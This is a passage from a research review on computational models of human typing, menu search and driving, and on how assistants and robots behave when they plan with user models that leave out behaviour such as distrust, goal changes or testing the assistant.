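Neither typing study tests whether the model can predict an individual. Shi and colleagues fitted their bounds to the average performance of a group, then set all three bounds to extreme values to see how wide a range of typists the model could produce. The resulting one-finger speeds ranged from 7.6 to 53.9 words per minute. People in a large online study ranged from 3.9 to 70.9, and Shi and colleagues estimate that the model covers about 97% of the distribution.

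A model must cover a range of typing speeds to match individuals, but a setting of the bounds that makes the simulated typist as slow as a given person may make it slow for a different reason. At the slowest setting, the simulated typist moves the finger slowly and checks the text after every key press, whereas a slow human typist may spend the time hunting for the next letter.

A test with age groups shows the difficulty of matching real behaviour. Shi and colleagues kept the bounds for vision and the finger fixed and fitted only the rate of memory decay, separately for each group.

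| Age | People, words per minute | Model, words per minute | Fitted decay rate λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 34.1 | 31.0 | 0.03 |
| 20–29 | 32.3 | 29.8 | 0.04 |
| 30–39 | 29.2 | 28.7 | 0.10 |
| 40–49 | 24.4 | 27.1 | 0.26 |
| 50–59 | 22.2 | 25.7 | 0.29 |

Shi and colleagues describe this result as a successful prediction and report a correlation of −0.96 between typing speed and memory decay rate. A strong correlation was to be expected, because they chose each decay rate to bring the model closer to that age group's typing. Between the youngest and oldest groups, people's speed falls by 11.9 words per minute and the model's by only 5.3, so faster forgetting explains less than half of the decline. They acknowledge leaving out age-related changes in vision and motor control. An assistant that attributed all of the slowing to memory might keep asking a 55-year-old to check the text when larger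 keys would help more.

The model also can't reproduce experts who type without looking, who are too fast for it, or some people with Parkinson's disease, who make more errors than its utility function allows for. A related problem affects simulations of the body, which combine reinforcement learning with a model of muscles and bones. *Thermodynamic Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) reports that these simulations closely match human performance on some measures, but that simulated users typically differ from one another less than people do. If a model family is too uniform, an assistant will treat unusual people as more typical than they are.

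People's behaviour also changes with practice. Bailly, Duarte and colleagues modelled how users learn a menu and found that they shift between reading down the list, going straight to a remembered position and looking at random. Their model predicts which strategy a person will use from the menu's design and the person's experience with it. The typing models describe only practised performance, so they would be of little use to an assistant helping someone on their first day with a new phone.

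The 2024 typing model uses a technique that would help an assistant adapt to individual users. Shi and colleagues trained a single policy that takes the values of the bounds as an input, and training took about six hours on one graphics card. Zhu and colleagues' filter was limited to eleven forgetting rates because each rate needed its own policy. With Shi and colleagues' approach, an assistant could evaluate any value in the range without training another policy.

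### Changing the task

When the task changes, the modeller has to calculate a new policy, which usually means training the simulated user again, much as a person has to practise on a new keyboard. This training uses no human data and leaves the bounds unchanged, so it doesn't count as refitting.

The menu model passes a simple test of this kind. In the second of the two experiments, some people knew the exact word they were looking for and others knew only its meaning. A simulated user who doesn't know the word can't tell from an item's length whether it might be the target, so they have to look at more items. Simulated searches averaged 2,183 milliseconds without the exact word and 1,458 with it. People were also slower without it. Chen, Bailly and colleagues count this as a success, but the test checked only which searches would be slower.

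The 2021 typing model matched people less closely when typing with two thumbs than with one finger. Switching to two thumbs cut the time between key presses by 112 milliseconds in people but by only 23 in the simulation. People also made more errors with two thumbs, while the simulated typist made fewer. Jokinen, Acharya and colleagues described the two-thumb version as work in progress. They suggest that people can move their thumbs quickly without losing track of them because the edges of the phone confine the movement, a constraint the model doesn't include.

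Shi and colleagues tested their simulated typist on two unusual keyboard layouts. On one designed for a single finger, it reached 34.8 words per minute, compared with 33.3 for people in an earlier study. On one designed for two thumbs, it reached 39.2, compared with 40.2 for people. These are good predictions, since the researchers retrained the typist without fitting its bounds to anyone's typing on these layouts. Predicting the improvement over an ordinary keyboard is a harder test than predicting speed. The two-thumb layout added 2.6 words per minute in the simulation and 4.2 in people, so the model correctly predicted an improvement but underestimated its size.

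The model may have failed to reproduce real differences between ordinary keyboards it was not trained on. People averaged 34.8 words per minute on Google's keyboard, 32.7 on SwiftKey and 30.5 on GO Keyboard, while the simulated typist typed between 28.3 and 28.6 on all three. However, different people had chosen these keyboards, which may explain part of the difference in their speeds.

*Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation Under Uncertainty* (Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta, 2021) models drivers who divide their attention between the road and a task inside the car. The simulated driver looks away from the road when the expected benefit outweighs the growing uncertainty about it. The paper reports that the model's predictions fit the human data on its measures of how drivers adapt, and that unsafe behaviour can result from a reasonable compromise between conflicting goals. In a 2023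 study, Yueyang Wang and colleagues modelled pedestrians judging an approaching car with imperfect vision. The simulated pedestrians accepted gaps in traffic and set off in much the same way as people. The car's speed influenced their decisions, as well as the time left to cross. Earlier research had treated this influence of speed as a human bias, but in the model it is a sensible response to uncertain vision. Both models match patterns across a group of people, which is closer to matching averages than to predicting what one driver or pedestrian will do.

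### Adding an aid

Jokinen, Acharya and colleagues also gave their simulated typist a phone keyboard that corrected either 50% or 90% of slips onto a neighbouring key. The typist learned to type faster and less accurately, and checked the text less often. Some checking remained worthwhile even at the 90% rate, because the keyboard could not correct a tap that missed it altogether. The researchers did not compare these results with human behaviour.

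Shi and colleagues compared a similar prediction with human data. When they retrained their simulated typist with software that repairs about 80% of misspelled words, its speed rose from 28.9 to 30.9 words per minute. People who typed with autocorrect in an online study averaged 31.2. This close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because people in the same study who typed with one finger and no autocorrect averaged 30.6. That suggests a gain of 0.6 rather than 2 words per minute, although the two groups contained different people. According to the paper's text, the typist also uses the backspace key less with autocorrect, but the paper's table lists 3.2 backspaces per sentence with autocorrect and 2.4 in the basic test. The typist did glance at the text less often, but the online study didn't record where people looked, so we can't tell whether they also checked less.

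In *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, Jokinen and colleagues (2025) predict that drivers will look away from the road for longer when the car keeps itself in the lane, and that the size of this effect depends on how demanding the surroundings are. They validated their driving model against two driver datasets. Of the studies discussed here, this model comes closest to predicting how people react to an assistant.

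Lane-keeping and autocorrect are still much simpler than the assistants in the previous sections. They do the same thing for everyone, so users can get used to them. An assistant that infers a user's limits will change its behaviour as it learns, so a user who has adapted to it may later mispredict what it will do.

| Task | What the model matched in people | Standard it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Menu search, Chen and colleagues | Where people look, depending on the target's position | Averages; new conditions in direction only |
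| Selection by gaze, Chen and colleagues | Effects of target size and distance | Averages |
| Typing, Jokinen, Acharya and colleagues | Eight of ten measures within one standard deviation | Averages, with nothing fitted |
| Typing, Shi and colleagues | Most basic measures, and speed on two new layouts | Averages and, for speed, new conditions |
| Driving, Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta | How drivers adapt their attention | Averages |
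| Road crossing, Wang and colleagues | Accepted gaps and the time of setting off | Averages |
| Driving with aids, Jokinen and colleagues | Glances away from the road | Reactions to an assistant, for a fixed aid |

No study in the table estimates one person's bounds and then predicts what that person does next. Jacob and colleagues' work on chess comes closer because it predicts actual moves, but it estimates search depth for groups of players.

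### Predictors learned from data

An assistant could also use an imitative model, trained on records of people's behaviour. The best-known recent example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. (Çelikok and colleagues and many others use "centaur" in an unrelated sense, for a human and an AI system working as a team.) Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a large language model on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every case, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants in these experiments better than existing cognitive models did.

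Centaur was compared mostly with standard psychological models such as prospect theory. Carefully built computationally rational models might have changed the result, but there is little reason to expect a reversal. A model that can adjust billions of parameters to match people's choices has an obvious advantage over one with a single forgetting rate. Even Jacob and colleagues' model of limited search, which included a theory of people's limits, predicted chess moves hardly better than the best alternative. A learned model is probably the better predictor when there is plenty of data and the conditions are the same as those in which the data were collected.

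When the task changes, a computationally rational model is arguably a better choice than one fitted to records of past behaviour. Such records are a particular problem for an assistant, according to *MARLUI* (Langerak, Christen and colleagues, 2022), because they usually come from people using an interface that doesn't adapt. Once the assistant begins to adapt the interface, people change how they use it, and the records no longer describe their behaviour. With a computationally rational model, a designer can recalculate the user's policy with the assistant present.

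Langerak and colleagues built an assistant for a virtual reality program in which people design a game character. The assistant fills a small toolbar with the items the user is likely to want next. It learned entirely from a simulated user, which was learning to use the changing toolbar at the same time. Real people completed the task about as fast with it as with assistants trained on human data. This result is useful to anyone who has no human data yet. It is weaker evidence that the simulated user was realistic, because a toolbar can help as long as the user model correctly predicts which items people need and in what order.

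The evidence that learned models fail when the task changes is weaker than the argument implies. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments with a new cover story or a changed structure, and it still predicted people's choices well. These changes were small compared with adding an assistant, but so are most of the changes used to test computationally rational user models. To settle the question, researchers would have to give both kinds of model the same task, change it, and compare how well each predicts what people do. None of the studies above does this.

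Centaur's critics object to how it behaves outside the experiments it was trained on. Jeffrey Bowers, one of the psychologists who had called the utility functions in Bayesian models arbitrary, found with colleagues that Centaur could recall far longer lists of digits than any person. Evidently, it could predict people's choices well without having the limits of human memory. An assistant that used such a model could badly misjudge when to give reminders, because it would be planning for a user who hardly ever forgets.

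The same concern applies to language models that play the part of a user. *MyoInteract* (2026), a paper on simulating the body, mentions that researchers have begun to use large multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to simulate users. These models can attempt tasks that would take months to formulate as a POMDP, such as complaining about a late delivery. A designer can tell the model to act like a forgetful customer, but that doesn't set a rate of forgetting that the assistant could estimate. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which applies computational rationality to people reading explanations of AI decisions, notes more generally that models trained to reproduce behaviour typically don't represent the cognitive processes behind it.

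A designer could combine the two approaches, using a learned model to predict what people tend to want and a computationally rational one to predict how their limits affect the way they pursue it. The menu model already does something somewhat similar. Its simulated user judges whether two commands belong together using people's ratings, and the theory determines only where the user looks next.

### Objections to the tests

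All of these tasks are short and have clear goals. A menu search takes a few seconds, and the typists sat and copied sentences without distractions. Jokinen, Acharya and colleagues point out that people normally compose their messages while they type, may be walking, and get notifications. They expect that a modeller could add these activities as further tasks, with another level of control that divides attention between them. The driving models show that this can work for two tasks. It is unknown whether it would work for an afternoon of writing, and the computation alone might prevent it. Even for a menu of eight items, Chen, Bailly and colleagues' model has up to 800 million possible states, although the simulated user encounters far fewer in practice.

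The modellers usually choose the utility function themselves. In the menu model, a wrong selection carries the same penalty as ten seconds of searching, which Chen, Bailly and colleagues chose to make accuracy more important than speed. The simulated user and the participants were both right 99% of the time. Someone at home who can open the menu again might be less careful. One objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The modellers reply that they choose a simple function in advance, so they can't shape the predictions to fit the data. This is a fair reply for the menu study, but the objection is stronger when a modeller changes the function to reproduce a known difference, as Shi and colleagues did for the balance between speed and accuracy. With less weight on accuracy, their simulated typist left errors in 1.4% of characters instead of 0.1%, while people in the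 online study left errors in 2.3%.

The choice of utility function also makes it harder to identify the bounds. A person may type quickly because they have an accurate finger or because they don't mind mistakes, and we can't tell which from speed alone. Modellers therefore compare several measures at once. A careless typist leaves more errors in the text, and eye movements show whether the typist checked for them. Shi and colleagues also removed the memory component from their model, and it no longer typed like a person, which is some evidence that the component is needed. But showing that typists have limited memory is much easier than measuring the memory of one typist, as the results for age groups suggest.

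Emotion and social motives are almost entirely missing from these tests, mainly because the tasks leave no room for them. Shi and colleagues mention that people may accept mistakes in a chat with friends but take more care over a formal letter. Their model can represent this difference by changing the weight on accuracy, if someone works out what the weight should be, but it can't represent a person who stops halfway through the letter because they are no longer sure they want to send it.

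## Behaviour the user model has no room for

The typing models can't produce a user who abandons a letter halfway, whatever their bounds are set to. An assistant that planned with such a model could only attribute the pause to slow fingers, slow eyes or doubts about what was already on the screen. The model family, which is the set of possible users the assistant can distinguish between, is misspecified because none of its members behaves as the real user does.

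The argument that misspecification is dangerous for a planning assistant has four steps.

1. The assistant values each of its actions by averaging over the reactions that users in its model family can produce.
2. A reaction with a probability of zero adds nothing to that average, however bad its consequences, so the assistant never prepares for it.
3. If the user reacts that way anyway, Bayes' rule can only move probability around within the family. It favours whichever member makes the event least improbable.
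4. The assistant can therefore become confident about its user and be wrong.

The averaging and the neglect of impossible reactions follow from the definition of expected return. The claim about Bayes' rule holds only if some member of the family allows the event, if only as an accident. If every member gives the event zero probability, the rule divides zero by zero and yields no belief, so the assistant can't draw a false conclusion from the event.

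### A user who distrusts the hint

In the two-arm task, the user has to remember a cue for two steps, and the assistant initially treats forgetting rates of 0.1 and 0.9 as equally likely. Suppose it opens with the action hint, which has the highest average value. Under its user model, a user who has forgotten the cue always accepts the hint, and a user who remembers it goes to the correct arm except for a slip, with probability 0.02.

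The real user forgets at a rate of 0.9 and distrusts advice. They have lost the cue, ignore the hint, guess, and go to the wrong arm. According to the model, this can only happen to someone who had the cue and slipped:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \theta = 0.1) = 0.81 \times 0.02 = 0.0162, \qquad P(\text{wrong} \mid \theta = 0.9) = 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002.$$

The ratio is 81 to 1, so the assistant assigns a 98.8% probability to the user having the good memory. It expects them to succeed without help 90% of the time, or 88% if it also allows for slips in this prediction. It therefore stays silent on the next attempt, although the user's true success rate without help is 50.5%.

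It hasn't miscalculated. If everyone who forgets accepts hints, then refusing a hint really does show that the user remembered.

The assistant's belief about the user's memory doesn't settle with more attempts, because it depends on what the assistant has recently been doing. While the assistant is silent, the user goes wrong about half the time, and each wrong turn multiplies the odds of a bad memory by about five. After three wrong turns in a row, the assistant goes back to the action hint. The user ignores it again, and the next wrong turn multiplies the odds of a good memory by 81. A bad memory better explains the unaided failures, but a good memory better explains the refusals.

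### The same assumption in a published assistant

Zhu and colleagues build this kind of assumption into their simulated users, who always trust a memory hint and always take a suggested action when they are unsure enough. Suppose a person with a forgetting rate of 1 stands at the junction, has had no reminder, and refuses the hint by turning the opposite way. Every guessed memory for that rate is blank, so the model treats the person's choice as a coin toss. If a coin toss counts as unsure enough, the model gives the refusal a probability of zero, and the particle filter's weight for the true forgetting rate drops to zero as well. The published algorithm multiplies the old weight by a new likelihood at each update, so later evidence can't raise the weight again. The simulated users could never cause this because they always obeyed the rule.

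The model also excludes reactions other than distrust. The table lists some of them, with the explanation that an assistant of this type would probably infer for each.

| What the user does | The real reason | The likely inference |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the opposite way from a hint while unsure | They distrust the assistant | They remember the object |
| Waits at the junction although they know the way | They are testing whether the assistant will speak | They have forgotten, or made a random error |
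| Walks to the other arm | They have changed their mind about what they want | They have forgotten the object |
| Skips the room with the object | They rely on the assistant for the answer | They have almost no memory |

Two of these mistakes can sustain themselves. If a user changes their goal, the assistant will remind them of the old one, and when they ignore the reminders, they will look like someone who makes many errors. If a user skips the room because a hint always comes, they behave exactly like the simulated user with a forgetting rate of 1, so the assistant will keep giving action hints and the user will have good reason to keep skipping the room.

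De Peuter and Kaski's user model is more permissive, since a refusal always has some probability. But that probability depends only on how the user values the two actions, not on who made the suggestion. A distrustful user would therefore seem to the assistant to want something else or to misjudge the problem. Gori and colleagues argue more generally that assistants that treat the user as part of the environment cannot model strategic adaptation, of which testing the assistant is a simple case.

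### Replies to the argument

The problem in the two-arm task was that the assistant had no way to notice the gap in its user model. The gap alone is a poor objection, because every useful model leaves things out, and a model family that included every possible reaction would predict nothing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that ordinary Bayesian methods infer which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

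Averaged over the two types of user, the wrong turn had a probability of only 0.0082, a warning that the family predicted it poorly. The assistant divides by this number when it rescales its beliefs to add up to one, but keeps no record of it. It would have reached the same 98.8% if the family had predicted the event well and favoured one type by 81 to 1.

A second defence, adding noise to the user model, doesn't prevent the false conclusion in the two-arm model. Designers rarely leave a probability at exactly zero, and a softmax rule gives every action some chance. But the two-arm model already includes noise in the form of the slip, and the assistant could not have reached its false conclusion without the slip. Changing the slip probability doesn't help, because it appears in both likelihoods and cancels. The ratio is 81 to 1 whether the slip probability is 0.001 or 0.1.

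Where the designer adds noise matters more than how much. Suppose that users who have lost the cue also fail to follow the hint 2% of the time. Both types of user are then equally likely to take a wrong turn, so the refusal leaves the odds even. This prevents the false conclusion, but the assistant learns nothing from the refusal. After five refusals in a row, it still assigns a 98% probability to the user accepting the next hint, because the model treats each refusal as a separate accident.

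The best reply is that a false belief does no harm unless it changes what the assistant does, and this holds in the two-arm task. For a forgetful user who ignores all advice, silence has a value of 0.505, the memory hint 0.455 and the action hint 0.255. The assistant stays silent because it wrongly believes the user remembers, but silence is still the right choice because the user would ignore either hint.

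Whether this error is harmless depends on which actions are available. Suppose the assistant can also shut the door to the wrong arm, at a penalty of 0.3. The user then always succeeds, so shutting the door is worth 0.70. An assistant that knew the truth would shut it. The misled assistant expects about 0.90 from silence, so it leaves the door open and loses almost 0.2 on the next attempt. The error does harm only once the assistant has this useful action, which suggests that misspecification matters more as assistants become able to do more.

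### Widening the family

The obvious remedy is to add the missing type of user. Give a prior probability of 10% to someone who forgets at a rate of 0.9 and ignores advice, and split the rest evenly between the two original types. The new type takes the wrong arm after a hint with a probability of 0.495, so after the refusal

$$P(\text{forgetful, ignores advice} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.495}{0.1 \times 0.495 + 0.45 \times 0.0162 + 0.45 \times 0.0002} \approx 0.87.$$

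The assistant now expects unaided success only 56% of the time and shuts the door. One refusal was enough because a refusal is far more likely under the new type than under the others. The prior still matters, because if the new type starts at 1% instead of 10%, its probability reaches only 38% after the refusal. The assistant then estimates the value of silence at 0.75 and leaves the door open.

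Adding distrust to the user model in Zhu and colleagues' assistant would take fairly little work. They trained the user policies without an assistant present, so a distrustful user could share a policy with a trusting user who has the same forgetting rate, and only their reactions to hints would differ. Modelling a user with a different goal would require training new policies. To limit such training, Gori and colleagues suggest that the assistant hold policies for common subgroups, such as experts and novices, and work out which one a new user belongs to.

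The main difficulty is thinking of the type in the first place. Adding types also makes each observation less conclusive. Suppose the designer adds a type, with a prior probability of 10%, for users who test the assistant by always doing the opposite of what it suggests. If the user takes one wrong turn after a hint, the probability is now 64% that the user is a tester and 32% that the user is forgetful and distrustful. If testers usually have good memories, they need no help, and the assistant must observe more before it can tell whether to shut the door.

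### Trusting the model less when it fails

An assistant can also respond to a failed prediction without knowing its cause. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this for a small quadcopter crossing a room where a person is walking. The quadcopter uses a Boltzmann model that assumes the person is heading fairly directly for a known place. Researchers usually treat the model's inverse temperature, $\beta$, as a property of the person. Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the model is working, and the quadcopter updates its estimate of $\beta$ by Bayes' rule after each of the person's steps.

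Suppose the person can step towards the goal or away from it, and stepping away is worse by 0.5 (an invented figure). With $\beta = 10$, the model gives the bad step a probability of 0.007. With $\beta = 0.05$, it gives 0.49. One bad step multiplies the odds of the low $\beta$ by about 74, while one good step roughly halves them. The robot therefore loses confidence in the model after one bad step and takes six or seven good ones to regain it. The robot also gives old observations less weight over time, so that a long record of good predictions doesn't delay its reaction to a bad one.

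When confidence is low, the person's predicted positions spread out across the room, and the robot gives the person more space. The robot can do this without identifying whether they are avoiding a spill or, in an example from the paper, looking for a mislaid phone. Which behaviour counts as an anomaly depends on the model family. Searching for a phone is an anomaly under this robot's model, but it is the central case for a model of forgetting.

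Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people, then replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space, so the people couldn't react to the robot. When some of them walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance. Robots with $\beta$ fixed at 10 or at 0.05 came closer to the person and took longer. When people headed for a place that was missing from the robot's list, all three robots kept similar distances, and the adaptive one was several seconds faster. This second result supports the reply that some errors are harmless, at least for safety. Later work on the method includes *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026).

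An assistant can't copy this robot directly. A quadcopter that has low confidence in its predictions can keep away from the person, but an assistant's job is to affect what its user does. In the two-arm task, an assistant with no confidence in its predictions would expect even odds of success with or without a hint. It would give no hints, because they carry penalties. If it could shut the door, it would do so for everybody who behaved unexpectedly, including the people who remembered the cue.

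### Detecting that no hypothesis fits

Bobu and colleagues apply the idea to a robot arm that learns what people want. The arm moves a cup of coffee, and a person guides the arm to show how it should move. The robot considers 19 ways of weighting three features of the path, including its distance from the table and from a laptop. It estimates how well each weighting explains the person's behaviour. If all 19 fit poorly, the person probably cares about something other than those three features.

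Twelve people gave demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot identified the right feature with high confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot's features did not cover, it rightly had low confidence in every weighting of those features.

In a third test, people again kept the cup away from their body, but they started from a different position, and some of their routes happened to avoid the laptop too. From one of these routes, the robot wrongly concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. It could not detect the error because the wrong hypothesis fitted the route well. The robot might still carry the cup acceptably until someone moved the laptop.

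The check can also raise a false alarm. When people were asked to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the best path under the robot's formula drops it at once and keeps it low. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy even though the feature was on the list. The robot identified the feature clearly only after combining all twelve demonstrations.

Bobu and colleagues use a faster test for corrections made while the arm is moving. The robot compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower a cup, but someone trying to turn the cup upright may lower it by accident, with a push that is inefficient for lowering it. The robot then scales what it learns by the probability that the push concerned a feature it knows about.

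In a study with twelve other participants, ten with a technical background, this reduced the error in the arm's behaviour when people corrected something outside the robot's list. When they corrected something on the list, the error did not differ significantly from when the robot learned from every push. Participants also reported less unintended learning. They did not rate the robot significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because ignoring a correction does not teach the robot how to hold the cup.

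An assistant could apply a similar check in the two-arm task. A distrustful user who ignored ten hints would go wrong about five times. Even the user with the good memory, the type the assistant favours, has only about a one in four million chance of doing that. But a single wrong turn could be a slip. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that misspecification can pass for noise, and that richer hypothesis families make the problem worse because some hypothesis will usually fit a small amount of data. Their method also can't distinguish a missing preference from a wrong assumption about how people make errors. For an assistant that models forgetting, that is roughly the difference between a user who wants something else and a user whose memory works differently.

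### Planning for the worst and asking the user

A cautious assistant could choose the action whose worst possible result is best. In the two-arm task, if the family includes a user who ignores advice, the worst result is 0.255 for the action hint, 0.505 for silence and 0.70 for shutting the door. The assistant therefore shuts the door for everyone, which lowers the result for users with the good memory by about 0.2 on every attempt. If it can't shut the door, it stays silent for everyone and so never helps.

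The original argument also applies to worst-case planning, which accounts only for the reactions somebody included in the model. If the family contains only the two original types, the action hint is worth 0.75 with either one, so a worst-case planner would choose it and encounter the refusal.

Fisac and colleagues use a worst-case bound, which engineers can calculate, for the robot's deviations from its planned path. For the person, they use probabilities and accept plans with an estimated collision risk of up to 1%. They explain that a person might end up almost anywhere, so a robot that had to rule out every collision could hardly move. Any guarantee about the person also depends on how accurate the model of that person is.

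Asking the user may be easier than any of this. After the refusal, an assistant with the wider family could ask whether the user had remembered the cue. It still assigns a 13% probability to the good memory, in which case silence would be better than shutting the door by about 0.2. A truthful answer is therefore worth about 0.026 per attempt. Over two further attempts, that would slightly outweigh a penalty of 0.05 for asking.

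People can't always correctly explain their own behaviour. De Peuter and Kaski assume that users are unaware of their biases and so can't report them. Distrust is probably easier to report than forgetting, because someone who ignored a hint usually knows that they meant to. But a user with a false memory would sincerely say that they remembered the cue.

Instead of asking questions, the assistant can learn from the user's reactions, as De Peuter and Kaski's planner does. In the two-arm task, it could stay silent on one attempt to test the user's memory and give a hint on another to test their trust. Both methods require a model of how likely each type of user is to give each answer or reaction. A designer who assumes that everyone answers truthfully leaves out the user who says "yes, I remembered" to stop the questions.

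## What happens when the assistant plans with the wrong user model

Several groups have trained an assistant with one user model and then tested whether it still helps a user who doesn't fit that model. Most of those users were simulated and few of the models included cognitive bounds, but the experiments give some idea of which errors do harm.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to explain why a wrong model matters more in cooperation than in competition. In the competitive game, the planner prepares for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points. If the opponent makes a mistake, the planner gets 7. In the cooperative game, the planner chooses the branch where the two players can earn 8 together. If its partner then makes a mistake, they get 1, the lowest score available. Assuming a perfect opponent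 is therefore safe in competition, but an assistant that assumes a perfect user relies on moves the user may not make.

### Users who are still learning what they want

An assistant that takes every choice as a sign of what the user likes will misread a user who is still learning what they like. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study this in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, using a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payout rates. In their version, the user asks for a machine, and the assistant plays either that machine or another. The user sees whether it pays out, but the assistant doesn't, so it can learn about the machines only from the user's requests.

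The experiments used four machines and 50 rounds, with each machine's pay-out rate equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of four such machines pays out 80% of the time on average, so always playing it would yield about 40 pay-outs. The best unaided learner fell 3.2 pay-outs short of that.

Chan and colleagues trained six assistants, one for each of these simulated users:

- The greedy user plays the machine with the best record so far, except for one random choice in ten.
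- The win-stay user keeps a machine after a pay-out and otherwise switches to another at random.
- The Thompson user picks each machine with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.
- The upper-limit user favours machines that might still turn out to be good, with some noise. Earlier researchers had used this rule as a model of people.
- The Gittins user follows the best possible strategy for a closely related problem.
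- The informed user knows the pay-out rates from the start and picks the best machine, except for the same share of random choices as the greedy user.

Every assistant then helped every user. The table gives the change in pay-outs compared with no assistance, with matching pairs in bold.

| User the assistant met | Trained for greedy | Win-stay | Thompson | Upper-limit | Gittins | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
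| Greedy | **2.13** | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay | 0.94 | **3.75** | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | **0.60** | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper-limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | **2.43** | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | **−0.71** | −1.50 |
| Informed | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | **1.46** |

The matching assistant helped every user except the Gittins user, whose strategy left almost nothing to improve. When one of the five learners had an assistant trained for a different user, the assistant helped in 10 of the 25 pairs and did worse than no assistance in the other 15.

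Mistaking one type of user for another could be harmless even when the reverse mistake was harmful. The assistant trained for the greedy user helped the win-stay, Thompson and upper-limit users, but every assistant trained for another user harmed the greedy one. Chan and colleagues write that the assistant trained for the Gittins user hurt performance across the board, although the upper-limit user gained 0.74 from it. The Thompson, upper-limit and Gittins users each did better with a mismatched assistant than with the matching one, by less than 0.1 for the first two and by 0.43 for the Gittins user. These differences may come from the approximate training.

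The worst mistake was to treat the greedy user as informed. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of mistake can leave both players stuck on the worse machine. Suppose the user knows that one machine pays out half the time but doesn't know that a new one pays out 70% of the time. The greedy user tries the new machine, loses, and asks for the familiar one. An assistant that thinks the user is informed plays whichever machine they have requested most often. Once the user requests the familiar machine and the assistant plays it in the same round, neither ever switches. The user gets no more results from the better machine, so they keep requesting the familiar one, and the assistant takes each request as further evidence of what they want.

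An assistant that knows its user is learning can avoid this problem. In one variant, the assistant could either play a machine itself or let the user choose. It first tried out the machines on the user's behalf, then watched what the user picked, and in the last rounds played the machine it judged best. The assistant trained for an informed user skipped the first step.

Chan and colleagues also measured how well an observer could estimate the pay-out rates from five requests. For the greedy, Thompson and upper-limit users, an observer who assumed an informed user estimated the rates less accurately after the requests than before seeing any. The estimate was worst for the upper-limit user, but that user gained 1.28 from the assistant trained for an informed user.

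### A kitchen with the wrong partner

Carroll and colleagues ran their main experiment in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers collected about 16 usable games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, split them in half and trained a model to imitate the players in each half. One model served as the assistants' user model, and the other as the simulated user the assistants would work with.

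Some assistants learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a small population of similar assistants, so in effect their user model was a partner who played as they did. Others learned by playing with the imitative model. In simulation, the self-trained assistants scored very well with each other, but with the simulated user they struggled to match the score of a plain copy of the imitative model. In a kitchen with two pots, for instance, the self-trained assistant used only the upper one and waited for soup from that pot while its partner filled the lower one. The assistants trained with the imitative model did much better with the simulated user, though not as well as assistants trained with the exact user they would meet.

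Carroll and colleagues got less encouraging results from an assistant that searched ahead for a near-optimal plan, using the user model to predict its partner's moves. The search was computationally feasible in only two of the kitchens. The planner did better with the exact model of its partner than a planner that assumed an optimal partner, but when it used the model from the other half of the data, it often got stuck in a loop with its partner for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing.

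This is surprising because both models came from people playing the same game, and Carroll and colleagues expect them to be closer to each other than to any real person. Part of the problem was that, to make the search computationally feasible, the researchers replaced the user model's probabilities with its single most likely move and made the simulated user behave the same way. If each player then waits for the other to move first, neither makes a random move that would end the wait. The assistant that learned from the same imperfect model with its probabilities intact did not have this problem. A planner that considers only the most likely reaction probably needs a much more accurate user model than one that averages over several possible reactions.

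The researchers then tested three of the learned assistants with 60 people recruited online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one assistant. The assistant trained with the imitative model scored highest in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than both self-trained assistants, although the gap was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-trained assistants' rigid habits, something the simulated user couldn't do. In the two kitchens without a clear advantage, the imitative model was a poor model of people.

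These figures exclude 41 games in which people hardly tried to cook and instead watched the assistant or got in its way, perhaps to find out where it would fail. With those games included, the advantage over the population-trained assistant remained significant, but the advantage over the assistant trained with copies of itself narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The excluded players behaved much like the user who tests the assistant, and none of the user models accounted for that behaviour.

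The imitative model may have helped because it behaved more randomly than a self-trained partner, rather than because it resembled people. The randomness exposed an assistant trained with it to a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, partly because training with a population of partners should also make an assistant more robust, and it didn't. But their population had only three members, all trained in the same way, so this result is weak evidence against the explanation.

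### When a simple model is good enough

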